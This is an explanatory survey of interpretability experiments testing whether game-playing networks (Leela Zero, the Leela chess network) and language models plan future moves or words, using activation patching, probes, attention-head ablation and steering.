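A network can estimate how good a position is without representing any particular later move. To test whether representations of later moves influence which move the Leela networks choose, researchers have changed activations inside both networks in positions where the right choice depends on something many moves away. The simplest of these positions is from Go.

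### Ladders in Leela Zero

A Go player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In a ladder, the attacker leaves the group with only one such point. The defender plays there, which leaves the group with two empty points next to it, and the attacker fills one of them. These moves repeat, forming a staircase of stones across the board, until the group reaches the edge and the defender loses it. If another of the defender's stones already lies in the path, the group escapes when it reaches that stone, which Go players call a ladder breaker.

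A person can judge a ladder by playing it out mentally, sometimes for dozens of moves, so the task seems to need look-ahead. Many Go programs, from AlphaGo to KataGo, use a separate routine for it. Leela Zero has no such routine but judges simple ladders fairly well. Researchers built 50 pairs of boards, with and without a ladder breaker, and measured the probability that the policy gave to the move that continues the ladder. It was typically 39.7% without the breaker and 3.4% with it.

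The researchers then ran the network on a board without a breaker, copied in some activations from the matching board with one, and measured how much of the difference in the move's log probability between the two boards this reproduced. Copying in only channel 118, one of 256 in each block, across the first five of the network's 40 blocks of layers reproduced 79.9% of the difference. That is enough to lower the move's probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most influential channel reproduced 15.7%. The judgement passes through channel 118 early on, although many other channels help to form it and many later ones use it.

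Channel 118's early position in the network makes a move-by-move simulation unlikely. In a ladder, the chased group advances one point for every two moves, alternating between the two directions of the staircase. If the breaker is eight points away along the diagonal, the group needs about 32 moves to reach it. Each block contains two convolutions, and each convolution carries information one point further, so five blocks provide ten steps. That is too few to play out 32 moves in sequence, but enough to carry a signal along the diagonal from the breaker to the start of the ladder. In one example, the breaker needed at least four blocks to affect the ladder move, and channel 118 differed sharply between the two boards almost as soon as that was possible.

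The researchers also moved one of the attacker's stones so that the ladder no longer existed. The policy's output changed completely, but channel 118 hardly changed. The channel therefore seems to encode roughly whether a defending stone currently lies on that diagonal. In a simple ladder this determines the outcome, so the network can judge a long sequence correctly without representing any of its moves.

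The network's failures also fit a shortcut of this kind. It was much worse at judging ladders that started out shorter or longer than those in the main test, and it used a separate indicator for each of the four directions a ladder can run. The researchers attribute this to the training games, in which players rarely play a ladder out. All the breakers in the test were single stones, so the experiment does not show how the network handles more complicated ones.

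### Choosing the chess positions

Jenner and colleagues looked for representations of later moves in the Leela chess network, which keeps a separate list of activations for each square. The policy head scores a move using only the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, called the target square. The researchers guessed that the network similarly stores information about later moves in the lists for the squares those moves involve.

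The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles in which only one move keeps the advantage. To remove easy puzzles, they discarded any in which Little Demon 2, a convolutional network with 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10% probability to one of the winning side's moves. They also required the main network to give each of those moves at least 50%, because a network that fails a puzzle may be representing any of many wrong lines, and researchers don't know which one to look for. Finally, they required Little Demon 2 to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that there was one clear third move to find. About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5%.

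Patching also needed a second board for each puzzle. A program tried a few hundred small changes, each of which added a pawn, removed one, or moved another piece to an empty square. It kept those that cut the main network's probability for the winning move to below 10% but lowered the log odds from the weak network, Little Demon 2, by no more than 0.2. An enemy pawn that attacked the target square would fail this test because it would lower the weak network's log odds too much. Among the remaining changes, the program picked the one that altered the weak network's move probabilities least.

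### Following the information across the board

In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, the black king stands on h8 behind a pawn on h7. When that pawn captures the knight on g6, it opens the h-file, so the rook can give check by moving from d4 to h4. In the altered board, h6 is occupied, which blocks the line between h4 and the king, so the rook's move no longer gives check.

The researchers copied activations from the altered board into the run on the original, one square and one layer at a time. In an early layer, h6 necessarily mattered most, because the inputs differ only there. In a late layer, g6 mattered most, which follows from the design of the policy head. In the middle layers, h4 mattered most, even though it looks the same on both boards and the knight's move does not involve it. The natural explanation is that information about the obstacle passes from h6 to h4, where it affects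 the prospects of the rook's move, and then to g6, where it affects those of the knight's move.

The same sequence appears in the averages over all the puzzles. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, which would take a move from 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers excluded that square, the first move's target and the altered square, then found which of the remaining 61 squares did the most damage in each puzzle. Patching that square lowered the log odds by an average of 0.55, which would take a move from 50% to 37%. This comparison favours the other squares because it uses only the most damaging one in each puzzle.

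Disturbing h4 lowered both the win estimate and the probability the network gave to its chosen move. This also counts against the possibility that the network works out the rook's move only for its win estimate, after it has chosen a move. In that case, disturbing h4 would have lowered only the win estimate.

By contrast, patching the target square of the opponent's move had little effect of its own, even in puzzles where no other move ended there. Jenner's group suggests that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation. Another possibility is that making the network miss the best reply does not lower its rating of the first move.

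### Attention heads between present and future squares

If information on h4 affects the knight's move, some part of the network has to carry it to g6. Patching the attention heads one at a time showed that L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had a much larger average effect than any other head. Its grid has 4,096 weights, and in 29.8% of the puzzles the largest was the one that lets information pass from the third move's target square to the first move's.

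Setting that one weight to zero lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. Such a large effect from a single weight is remarkable because the network computes about 1.5 million of them for each position. But in most puzzles the log odds fell by less than 1.5, so either the information also travels by other routes or the choice depends less on it.

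Other heads seem to work in the opposite direction, from a future move to its consequences. The researchers inspected attention patterns and found 22 heads in which a square draws mainly on squares a knight's move away, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. To test whether these heads help evaluate the third move, they zeroed the attention weights that carry information out of its target square, but only in the heads for the piece that makes the move. They left the connection to the piece's starting square intact so that the network could still represent the move.

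In the knight puzzle, this would cut h4 off from every square except d4 in the rook heads, and so hide the rook's attack on the king. The experiment used longer puzzles, which continue past the third move. In 60% of them, the correct move's log odds fell by at least 1.5. Zeroing the same connections in heads for other pieces had little effect, and so did cutting off a random square. A network also needs these heads to compute what a piece attacks now, so they are not specific to look-ahead. But the damage depends on both the right square and the right type of piece, which ties the result to a future move.

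### Reading the third move

The third line of evidence is a probe that copies the way an attention head compares two squares. Let h₁ be the activations on the first move's target square and h_y those on some other square y. Apart from a constant, the probe gives y the score

(U h_y) · (V h₁)

where U and V are learned matrices that each reduce 768 numbers to 32. The square with the highest score is the probe's prediction for the third move's target. A second probe of the same form then looks for the square the piece comes from.

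On puzzles held back from training, the first probe predicted the right target square 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights. This comparison does not show how well a separate network of moderate size, the equivalent of the text readers used with language models, could predict the third move if trained directly on the board.

The researchers also could not use the probe to control play. Jenner told Filan that making the network switch to a different line by adding a vector would have been better evidence, and that his group had no such result. Their interventions impair the network's choice of move but do not replace one plan with another.

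### Where the effects appear

In 83% of the filtered puzzles, the first two moves end on the same square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it. The share was 47% before filtering. Nearly all the effects are weaker in the remaining 17% of filtered puzzles. For L12H12 the result reverses in those puzzles, and zeroing the single weight has less effect than zeroing the other 4,095. The head may therefore be part of a mechanism for sacrifices rather than one that carries information between future and present moves in general.

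In the discussion under his post, Jenner wrote that effects were often small and results noisy on tactical puzzles that had not been filtered with the weak network, and that the same mechanisms are much rarer in random positions. Some puzzles show no effect even after filtering. He told Filan that some look-ahead probably happens in every position, but that simpler rules often find the move anyway, and in those cases removing the look-ahead changes nothing. The experiments cannot distinguish this explanation from one in which the network looks ahead only in some positions.

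However, the filter selected puzzles because a small network fails them and the large one solves them, not because they show the effect. The findings therefore concern whatever lets the large network do better. Within that set, they support the first three claims on the ladder described earlier: the network represents a later move, does so early enough to affect its choice of move, and chooses differently when something disturbs the representation.

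### Seven moves and two lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to longer lines. He sorted puzzles by where the moves land, numbering the target squares in order of first appearance. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle, because the knight and the pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands elsewhere. If all three moves land on different squares, the puzzle is a 123.

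Which heads mattered most depended heavily on the type of puzzle. L12H12 was the most important head in 112 puzzles and played a weaker role in the others. Puzzles in which all three moves end on one square depended more on two heads in layer 11, and in 123 puzzles no single head stood out. L12H12 carried more of the information when the line ended in checkmate, and another head in the same layer, L12H17, carried more when it did not.

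The fifth move's target square also affected the first move in most types of five-move puzzle. The size of this effect depended on where the third, fourth and fifth moves landed, in nearly the same way that the third move's effect depended on where the first three landed.

| Where three successive moves land | As moves 1 to 3 | As moves 3 to 5 | Effect of patching the last of the three squares |
|---|---|---|---|
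| The first two on one square, the last elsewhere | 112 | 11223 | Strong |
| On three different squares | 123 | 11234 | Moderate |
| The last two on one square | 122 | 11233 | Weak |

This regularity is some of the best evidence that the network doesn't use a separate rule for every tactic, because it suggests that the network applies one mechanism at different distances into the future. There are exceptions, such as one type of five-move puzzle in which L12H12 carried information from the third move instead of the expected fifth.

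The claim that the network considers moves up to seven ahead depends on weaker results. Using 2,200 puzzles with seven-move solutions, Cruz found that patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and that a probe for that move did only slightly better than on a network with random weights. He thinks seven moves is close to the limit. Probes could also decode the opponent's moves, although patching the squares of those moves had shown no clear effect, so a probe's success was again a poor guide to what the network's choice of move depends on.

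To see whether the network follows more than one line, he needed positions with two good options. The network had to give each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and be confident about how each line would continue. The first and third moves of the two lines also had to land on four different squares, and he excluded puzzles that end in checkmate. About 600 of Lichess's 4 million puzzles met these conditions. Disturbing the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other.

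The network must then hold information about a line that it does not choose, which is the fourth claim on the ladder. It could produce the shift toward A by scoring each line separately and leaving the comparison to the softmax function in its policy head. Suppose the first moves of A and B have probabilities of 50% and 40%, and the remaining moves share 10%. If the disturbance lowers B's logit by 1, A rises to about 67% even though its own logit has not changed, because the probabilities must add up to 100%. If the scores depend on how each line continues, this is search in a minimal sense, with two lines, a score for each and a choice between them. The effects were small, though, and the number of puzzles of each type ranged from 36 to 111.

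Jenner told Filan about a related test that his group tried on a few puzzles but never published. Each puzzle had two first moves that both led to checkmate. The network's win estimate stayed high when the researchers interfered with one move, but when they interfered with both, it fell by more than the sum of the two separate effects. This would happen if the network used a search that values a position by its best continuation. It would also happen if two separate pattern detectors fed the estimate and either one was enough to bring it near its maximum.

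### Solutions that disappear in the last layers

All these experiments used positions where the network gave the correct move a substantial probability. Sandmann and colleagues studied failures by applying the logit lens to the same network. They could not send an early layer's activations straight to the policy head because of the network's normalising steps, so they set the later layers' contributions to zero but kept the normalising steps. This gave them a complete set of move probabilities for every layer.

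The resulting policies get stronger with depth, but very unevenly. The table gives ratings from a tournament between the policies, with layers numbered from 0.

| Policy taken after | Rating |
|---|---|
| The input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| The whole network | 2268 |

Through the middle layers, the early policies' move rankings have almost no correlation with the final ranking. In one puzzle, the preferred move changed from a greedy capture to a check, then to a quiet rook move, and only at the end to the winning knight sacrifice. The policies start to improve sharply at about the depth where L12H12 operates, which fits the idea that information about later moves reaches the first move's square at that depth. Many other computations happen in those layers, so the timing alone is weak evidence.

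Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if a middle layer's policy ranks the right move first but the final policy does not. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner's group, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solves. A policy that changes from layer to layer will sometimes rank the right move first by chance, so they repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target square again stood out in the middle layers. Zeroing the single weight in L12H12 had a larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 in 61.6% of cases. A probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The signs of look-ahead are therefore not a by-product of studying only positions the network gets right.

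The network's late layers override the solution. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, with only one feed-forward layer left. Most of the solutions were sacrifices, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Training on search results does not explain this preference, because when the researchers ran the training search on these positions, it gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits.

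The researchers suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine, scores positions with hand-written terms for features such as king safety and threats, and by these measures the later layers favour safer moves than the earlier ones do. The researchers then steered the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

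Steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so its effect is not specific to puzzles that an earlier layer had solved. Sacrifices and attacks are correct far more often in chess puzzles than in ordinary games, so a general push toward aggressive moves would improve the score whether or not the network had already found the solution.

Another of their measurements limits the case for search. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value head gives a higher chance of winning when run on the position after the correct move than on the position after the move the network chose. A program that tried both moves and compared these estimates would almost always have picked the correct one, but the policy does not reliably do the equivalent within one forward pass, even one move deep. Look-ahead contributes to its choice in these positions,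 but a preference about the kind of move can outweigh it.

### Look-ahead or long patterns?

The reader who had suggested that the network recognises the pattern behind the knight sacrifice expanded on the objection under Jenner's post. They argued that the network also learns exceptions to its rule about a knight on g6. The sacrifice fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the rook, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. A network that had learned enough exceptions would need information about h4 to choose the knight's move. Patching h4 would then impair that choice, even though no part of the network had worked through the rook's move and evaluated the result. The reader concluded that Jenner's methods cannot distinguish such multi-move patterns from look-ahead, even in principle.

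The difference affects how a network handles new cases. If no training game contained a bishop that blocked this checkmate, a network relying on patterns would play the sacrifice and miss the defence, while a network that looked ahead would find the bishop's move using what it has learned about bishops in general.

Jenner replied that the two are ends of a continuous scale. A network could learn the exception for these exact squares, for the mirror image as well, for rook checkmates anywhere on the h-file, for all rook checkmates, or for any attack that a piece can block. Each pattern is more general than the one before, and no particular step turns a pattern into an algorithm. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle, citing the attention heads, which serve many different positions, as evidence that it is not at the lower end. The reader answered that human calculation is a different process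 that takes effort and can find combinations unlike anything the player has seen.

The reader later tested the network on composed chess problems, which specialists design to be hard to guess. The reader started with 193,704 problems from the website of a German association for chess composition, removed those with invented rules, checked the solutions with Stockfish, and kept 1,895 in which only one move wins. The network chose that move in slightly more than half of them, although its training games would have contained few positions of this kind.

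The reader argued that three further results suggest the network was recognizing patterns rather than calculating. First, it solved problems with deeper checkmates more often than those with shallow ones, although deeper checkmates should be harder to calculate. Second, its estimated chance of winning averaged about 40% when it found the winning move and about 30% when it did not. A player who has seen a forced checkmate should be nearly certain of winning. Third, the estimate fell to about zero when White had far less material, even in problems where the network had found the winning move.

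The first result is the least informative. Miłosz and colleagues saw the opposite trend when they tested a newer Leela network on forced mates. The reader's explanation is that composers of short problems have to put all their ingenuity into the first move, which makes it more surprising. If so, depth and surprise change together, and we can learn little from the trend about how the network finds its moves.

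The win estimates are harder to explain away. Suppose the network gives a 90% chance of winning when it detects the win, and 30%, as for unsolved problems, when it picks the right move without detecting the win. An average of 40% on solved problems would then mean that it detected the win in only a sixth of them. The true fraction may be even lower, because a group of very confident estimates should have stood out, and the reader found no great difference between the spread of estimates for solved and unsolved problems.

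Jenner largely accepted the data but disputed their interpretation. He thought the problems were so hard that the network often picks the right first move because it looks natural, without having found the reason it works. He had used the weak network to avoid such cases, because finding a move that a simple network cannot find is a sign of having noticed the tactic. The reader objected that this kind of filter could bias a test by selecting the puzzles that networks of this kind are bad at. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and he expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

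The two agree on more than their conclusions suggest. The composed problems are good evidence that the network does not often calculate a long win to its end, but Jenner never claimed that it did. Jenner's experiments show that a specific later move affects the present choice in a selected set of positions. Cruz also says that his results cannot separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching. In his data, the dependence on sacrifices and checkmates suggests a collection of patterns, while the reuse of one head for the third, fifth and seventh moves suggests a more general mechanism. Jenner's middle position is compatible with both findings.

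The open question is partly what the network stores on h4. A pattern that represents the rook's move to h4 and affects the choice of the knight's move counts as look-ahead in the sense used here, but one that only encodes whether h4 is available does not. Researchers could test this with the altered boards they already have. When h6 is occupied, the rook can still reach h4, but the move no longer gives checkmate. If the probe still predicted h4 just as often, with the knight's move held fixed, it would be detecting which squares the rook can use. If its prediction changed with the tactic, it would be detecting a move that the network predicts will work.

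Testing new cases, as the reader demanded, requires a different experiment. The reader proposed training a network to predict both the best move and whether a checkmate is coming, with one kind of tactic missing from the checkmate examples only. A network that looked ahead should still predict those checkmates. Jenner answered that a network might fill such a narrow gap even without looking ahead, because both predictions would draw on the same layers. Removing the tactic from all the training games would be a stricter test. For example, a network could be trained on games where bishops block other attacks but never drop back to block a rook's checkmate, then tested on whether it still plays the knight sacrifice with a black bishop on d2.

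## Intervening on planned words in language models

The chess experiments could spoil a planned move but could not replace it with another. In language models, researchers have come closer to a replacement. They can remove the word with which a model was going to end a line of verse, or insert a different one, and the model often writes the rest of the line to suit. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, showed this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line:

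He saw a carrot and had to grab it,

The model's most probable continuation was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The model could have produced this line by improvising, choosing plausible words one at a time and looking for a rhyme only at the end. Lindsey's group expected to find this. But a model that improvises may reach the end of the line with no rhyming word that fits, so choosing the last word first can help.

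### Tracing "rabbit" back to the first line

Each layer of a transformer has attention heads and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Single neurons in the feed-forward part often respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey's group therefore trained a transcoder, a separate network that reproduces the output of the feed-forward parts using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

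Replacing the feed-forward layers with the transcoder let the group calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers later ones. An attribution graph shows these effects for one prompt, traced back from one output token and pruned to the features that contribute most. The graph describes the substitute network, which reproduces the original imperfectly. It also takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. The researchers use the graphs to form hypotheses, which they test by changing activations in the original model.

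The graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline at the end of the first line, when the model had not yet written any of the second line and "rabbit" was still six words away. The sound of "grab it" activated features for words rhyming with "it", and these activated features for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit". A second graph, for "like", started from the same "rabbit" features. They promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a".

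### Removing the word and inserting another

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, the model used its other candidate, writing about a powerful habit instead of making the comparison. In another test, they suppressed both candidates and activated a feature for "green" that they had found in a different poem. They tried this at one token after another, and the last word changed only when they intervened at the newline.

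They then inserted the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, the model's second line ended in "night" without an insertion. With "green" inserted it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Both lines lose the rhyme but make sense. Others are more strained, such as one about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green". One line listed among the successes ends in "hare", which suggests that the inserted feature represents the idea of a rabbit as well as the word.

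A random disturbance might ruin a line, but it would not produce a sensible one about a rabbit. For this model and these poems, the experiments support the first three claims on the ladder described earlier, so they are good evidence of look-ahead.

How often the model plans words ahead is less clear. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder lacks features for some words or the model does not always plan. Across all the prompts they tried, which covered many subjects, their graphs gave a satisfying explanation about a quarter of the time. They present their cases as proof that a mechanism exists, and acknowledge that the limits of their tools biased the sample.

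### Steering toward a rhyme in 23 models

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on Claude, and training a transcoder is expensive. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a much simpler method on 23 open models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They collected first lines for ten rhymes, 105 lines for each, and recorded the activations at the end of every line. To steer from one rhyme to another, they added this vector at a single token:

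1.5 × (average activation for the new rhyme − average activation for the old rhyme)

For each model, they used the layer and token where steering worked best. They sampled 50 versions of the second line for each of 20 new first lines and counted how many ended in the rhyme they were steering toward. With steering, most models produced that rhyme about as often as they produced the correct rhyme without it. Steering did clearly worse only in the models that were worst at rhyming, such as the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 without instruction tuning.

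Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward an "-ight" rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test whether the earlier words lead up to the rhyme, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Suppose it completes "And stood for years, enduring every…" with an "-ick" word in 30% of attempts, but completes lines written to other rhymes with an "-ick" word in only 5%. The words before the gap then favour "-ick", even though the first line is no longer there to rhyme with. All 23 models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering favoured the new rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines favoured the original one.

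A shared subject could explain part of this. First lines that end in "night" or "light" are probably about the night sky more often than lines that end in "ring". A model that only stayed on the subject in the second line would then favour "-ight" words without planning a rhyme, and a steering vector averaged over such lines would encode some of the subject as well as the sound. Maar's group corrected sets of lines in which one end word was too common, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

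A second task used questions instead of verse. The answers were nouns such as "whale" or "elephant", and at the end of each question the researchers steered the models from one noun toward the other. Steering from a noun that takes "an" toward one that takes "a" made all 23 models write "an" less often and "a" more often, even though the article comes before the noun.

The method worked poorly for single words. When the researchers tried to make a line end in "night" instead of the rhyming word "light", they shifted the probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. These models therefore seem to prepare for a sound more than a particular word, while Claude's features represented words. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models.

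### Where the rhyme is stored

Most of these models could be steered only at the last word of the first line, which complicates the claim that they plan. That word, such as "fright", is already in the input, so a model can attend back to it when it needs a rhyme instead of planning one in advance. Changing the activations there is close to editing the prompt. The newline is more informative because it has no sound of its own, so the model must have moved or computed any rhyme information found there.

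*Where's the Plan?* tested both positions by activation patching. It used five pairs of first lines that differ in one word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from one run into the other. The paired words are near-synonyms, so the subject stays almost the same while the rhyme changes. The table shows how often the second line rhymed with the copied word when all layers at one token were patched, with 100 completions for each entry.

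| Model | Parameters | Patching the last word | Patching the newline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

Only the largest Gemma model made much use of the newline. Patching that model one layer at a time showed that the last word mattered in the early layers and lost its influence around layer 30 of 62, as the newline's influence grew. The effect at the newline peaked at 63% in layer 33, but the plausible range is wide (48% to 78%) because the test used only five pairs of lines.

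They traced this transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which carry information from the last word to the newline. Changing only the information these heads carry from the last word switched 57% of the lines to the new rhyme. Changing the same number of randomly chosen heads had no effect.

Probes alone would have suggested a different conclusion. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe could predict the rhyme word much better from the newline than from the first word of the second line. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3 70B thus encode information about the rhyme word at the newline but do not seem to use it there, much as the one-layer Othello network encoded the board but did not use it to choose moves.

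Both groups agree that Gemma 3 27B uses the newline. Maar's group found the same in Gemma 2 9B, which the other study did not test, so size alone does not determine whether a model uses the newline. Gemma 3 27B can also rhyme using the last word of the first line. When Maar and colleagues blocked later tokens from attending to just the newline or just that word, the model still rhymed well. It failed only when they blocked both. Lindsey's group did not examine the last word of the first line, so Claude may use it too.

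Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B that carry the rhyme into the second line. In four couplets, copying only those heads' outputs from a steered run reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the next token. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they affect the output mainly near the end of the second line. They contributed little when the model answered questions, so the two tasks depend on different parts of the network.

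### Planning or improvising

A model might rhyme correctly without planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) sets out criteria for detecting planning, using features from sparse autoencoders. First, a feature must encode a future token. The researchers test this by passing the feature's direction through the model's output head and checking whether the future token ranks near the top. Second, the feature must have an early influence. Suppressing it at an earlier position must change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the future token from the text.

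A feature that meets both criteria counts as planning. A feature that encodes the future token but matters only immediately before the model writes it counts as improvisation. The researchers don't classify the case if the future token already appears in the prompt, or if suppressing the feature turns the output into nonsense.

Given the couplet about the carrot, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes as well as Claude's line does. The model seems to have improvised this ending. No feature met both criteria at any point in the line, and features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where the sound of "grab it" and the idea of compulsion in "had to" both favoured that word.

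The apparent conflict with Maar's finding of implicit planning in models as small as 1 billion parameters may come from a difference between the tests. Nainani's criteria require the model to represent a particular future word, while Maar's steering requires it to represent only the sound. The sound of the first line could influence a small model's word choices even if the model doesn't pick the last word until it has to write it. The negative result also depends on the autoencoders, which covered only the feed-forward parts of the network and came from the version without instruction tuning.

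The same model sometimes planned when it wrote computer code. Nainani's group took 60 short Python problems that the model could solve, classified 13 solutions as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. In one problem, the model had to sort pairs by their second element. Python's sorting function takes an optional rule after a comma, and here the rule contains the number 1. Features for "1" were already active when the model wrote the comma. When the researchers suppressed them, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its tests. The comma is useful only because of what follows it, so this is an example of a current token that depends on a later one.

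Another case is less convincing. The model wrote a formula containing the number 2, and the earliest feature counted as planning for that "2" was in the first layer, at the word "find" in the problem description. The network is very unlikely to have worked out the formula by then. Nainani and colleagues note that some features pass both tests even though only one of each feature's ten top-ranked tokens is related to the task. Suppressing such a feature might disturb the answer for reasons other than planning.

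Gemma without instruction tuning solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. The researchers had picked problems that the tuned version solves, which guaranteed it a perfect score, so the gap between the two versions matters less than the gap between the two kinds of problem. They also found signs of planning in the untuned version and concluded that instruction tuning refines planning instead of creating it. Tuned models also scored higher in Maar's study, though untuned ones showed the effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also fine-tuned, so we can't tell from the original couplet what next-token prediction produces by itself.

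### Model size and the word before

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) splits planning into two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation causes the model to write a particular token more than one step later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that allow that token to follow. Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas" and already represents Austin. If this representation makes it write "Austin" two tokens later, the model has planned forward but not backward, because the word "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

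Their simplest test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. All five sizes of Qwen-3 model they tested did well when the right article was "a", which is far more common. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a". Those with 4 and 8 billion sometimes wrote "an" where it belonged, and the one with 14 billion did so more than 80% of the time.

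The smaller models failed even though they could calculate the answer. In a similar test, models had to write "is" or "are" before a number, and some calculated the number correctly but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

Using transcoders, Hanna and Ameisen found features for words like "accountant" that were active before the article ("a" or "an"). When they set these features to zero, the models wrote "an" less often where it was correct. When they multiplied the features by five in cases the models had got wrong, the models, including those with 4 and 8 billion parameters, did much better. Amplifying random features did not help.

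A feature for "accountant" might raise the probability of "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. But when the researchers amplified the feature and froze all the others, most of the effect disappeared, so the feature acts largely through intermediate features, including some that promote "an". The model might still treat "an accountant" as a single unit, like a long word, but Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1" in a sentence about dogs.

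Maar's smallest models also adjusted their articles, while Hanna and Ameisen's smallest never wrote "an". The prompts may explain the difference, because Maar's group began each prompt with two sample answers, "a bicycle" and "an airplane", which showed that both articles were possible.

The two groups disagree more seriously about couplets. Hanna and Ameisen found that the rhyme has little influence on most of the second line that Qwen-3 models write. Near the end, features that mark the approaching line break cause the model to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. Steering the rhyme features there changed the rhyme in about 40% of cases for the larger models, compared with an ordinary rhyming rate of about 60%.

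To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the steered line and the original one, kept steering toward the new rhyme, and let the model finish each. If the model had written the steered line to suit the new rhyme, that line should have ended in the rhyme more often than the original. Both did so equally often, about 40% of the time, which left enough room for improvement that a strong effect should have been visible.

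The tests differ in sensitivity. Maar's group removed the first line and stopped steering, so that only the words of the second line could have an influence, and tested whether those words favoured the rhyme at all. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the steering still pushed toward the rhyme and could have hidden a small contribution from the words. Together, the results suggest that in small models the rhyme slightly shapes the line, mostly near its end.

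In a small minority of couplets, Qwen-3 14B behaves more like Claude and has a feature for a specific word, such as "night", a few tokens before that word. Hanna and Ameisen activated such features while models continued simple children's stories. The models often wrote the word, but only a few of the continuations both made sense and led up to it with a suitable phrase, such as "in the night". Larger models produced such continuations more often, and the result depended on how strongly the features were activated.

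They suggest two reasons why planning appears late. The model has to learn a separate way of working backward for each kind of task, and there may be easier ways to lower its loss. Training on fixed text also reduces the pressure to plan. If the model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it, and the model can still predict "accountant" next. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output has to continue from its own mistakes.

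### Distance and depth

The planned word is two tokens ahead in the article test, six or seven in the carrot couplet and eight in the sorting problem. These distances are weak evidence of how many steps of reasoning a model can perform in one forward pass. Once "rabbit" is in the activations at the newline, attention can retrieve it at later tokens, and keeping it available for twenty tokens takes no more computation than for six.

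The model plans the rhyme and works toward it in only a few steps. At the newline, the sound of the first line leads to a rhyme, which leads to a candidate word. In a later forward pass, the candidate word leads to a comparison, which leads to "like". Lindsey's group found a chain of similar length when it asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with ones for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". The Dallas features also had some direct influence on "Austin".

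Maar and colleagues cite an argument by Kambhampati and others that a system that spends constant time on each token cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. They answer that people also have limited planning abilities and still plan their speech, and that rhyming needs only a simple kind of planning. But the fixed time per token does matter for more ambitious planning. In Gemma 3 27B, information about the rhyme reaches the newline token about halfway through the network, so checking at that token whether a good line could end in the chosen word would have to happen in the remaining half.

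### A goal or a constraint on style?

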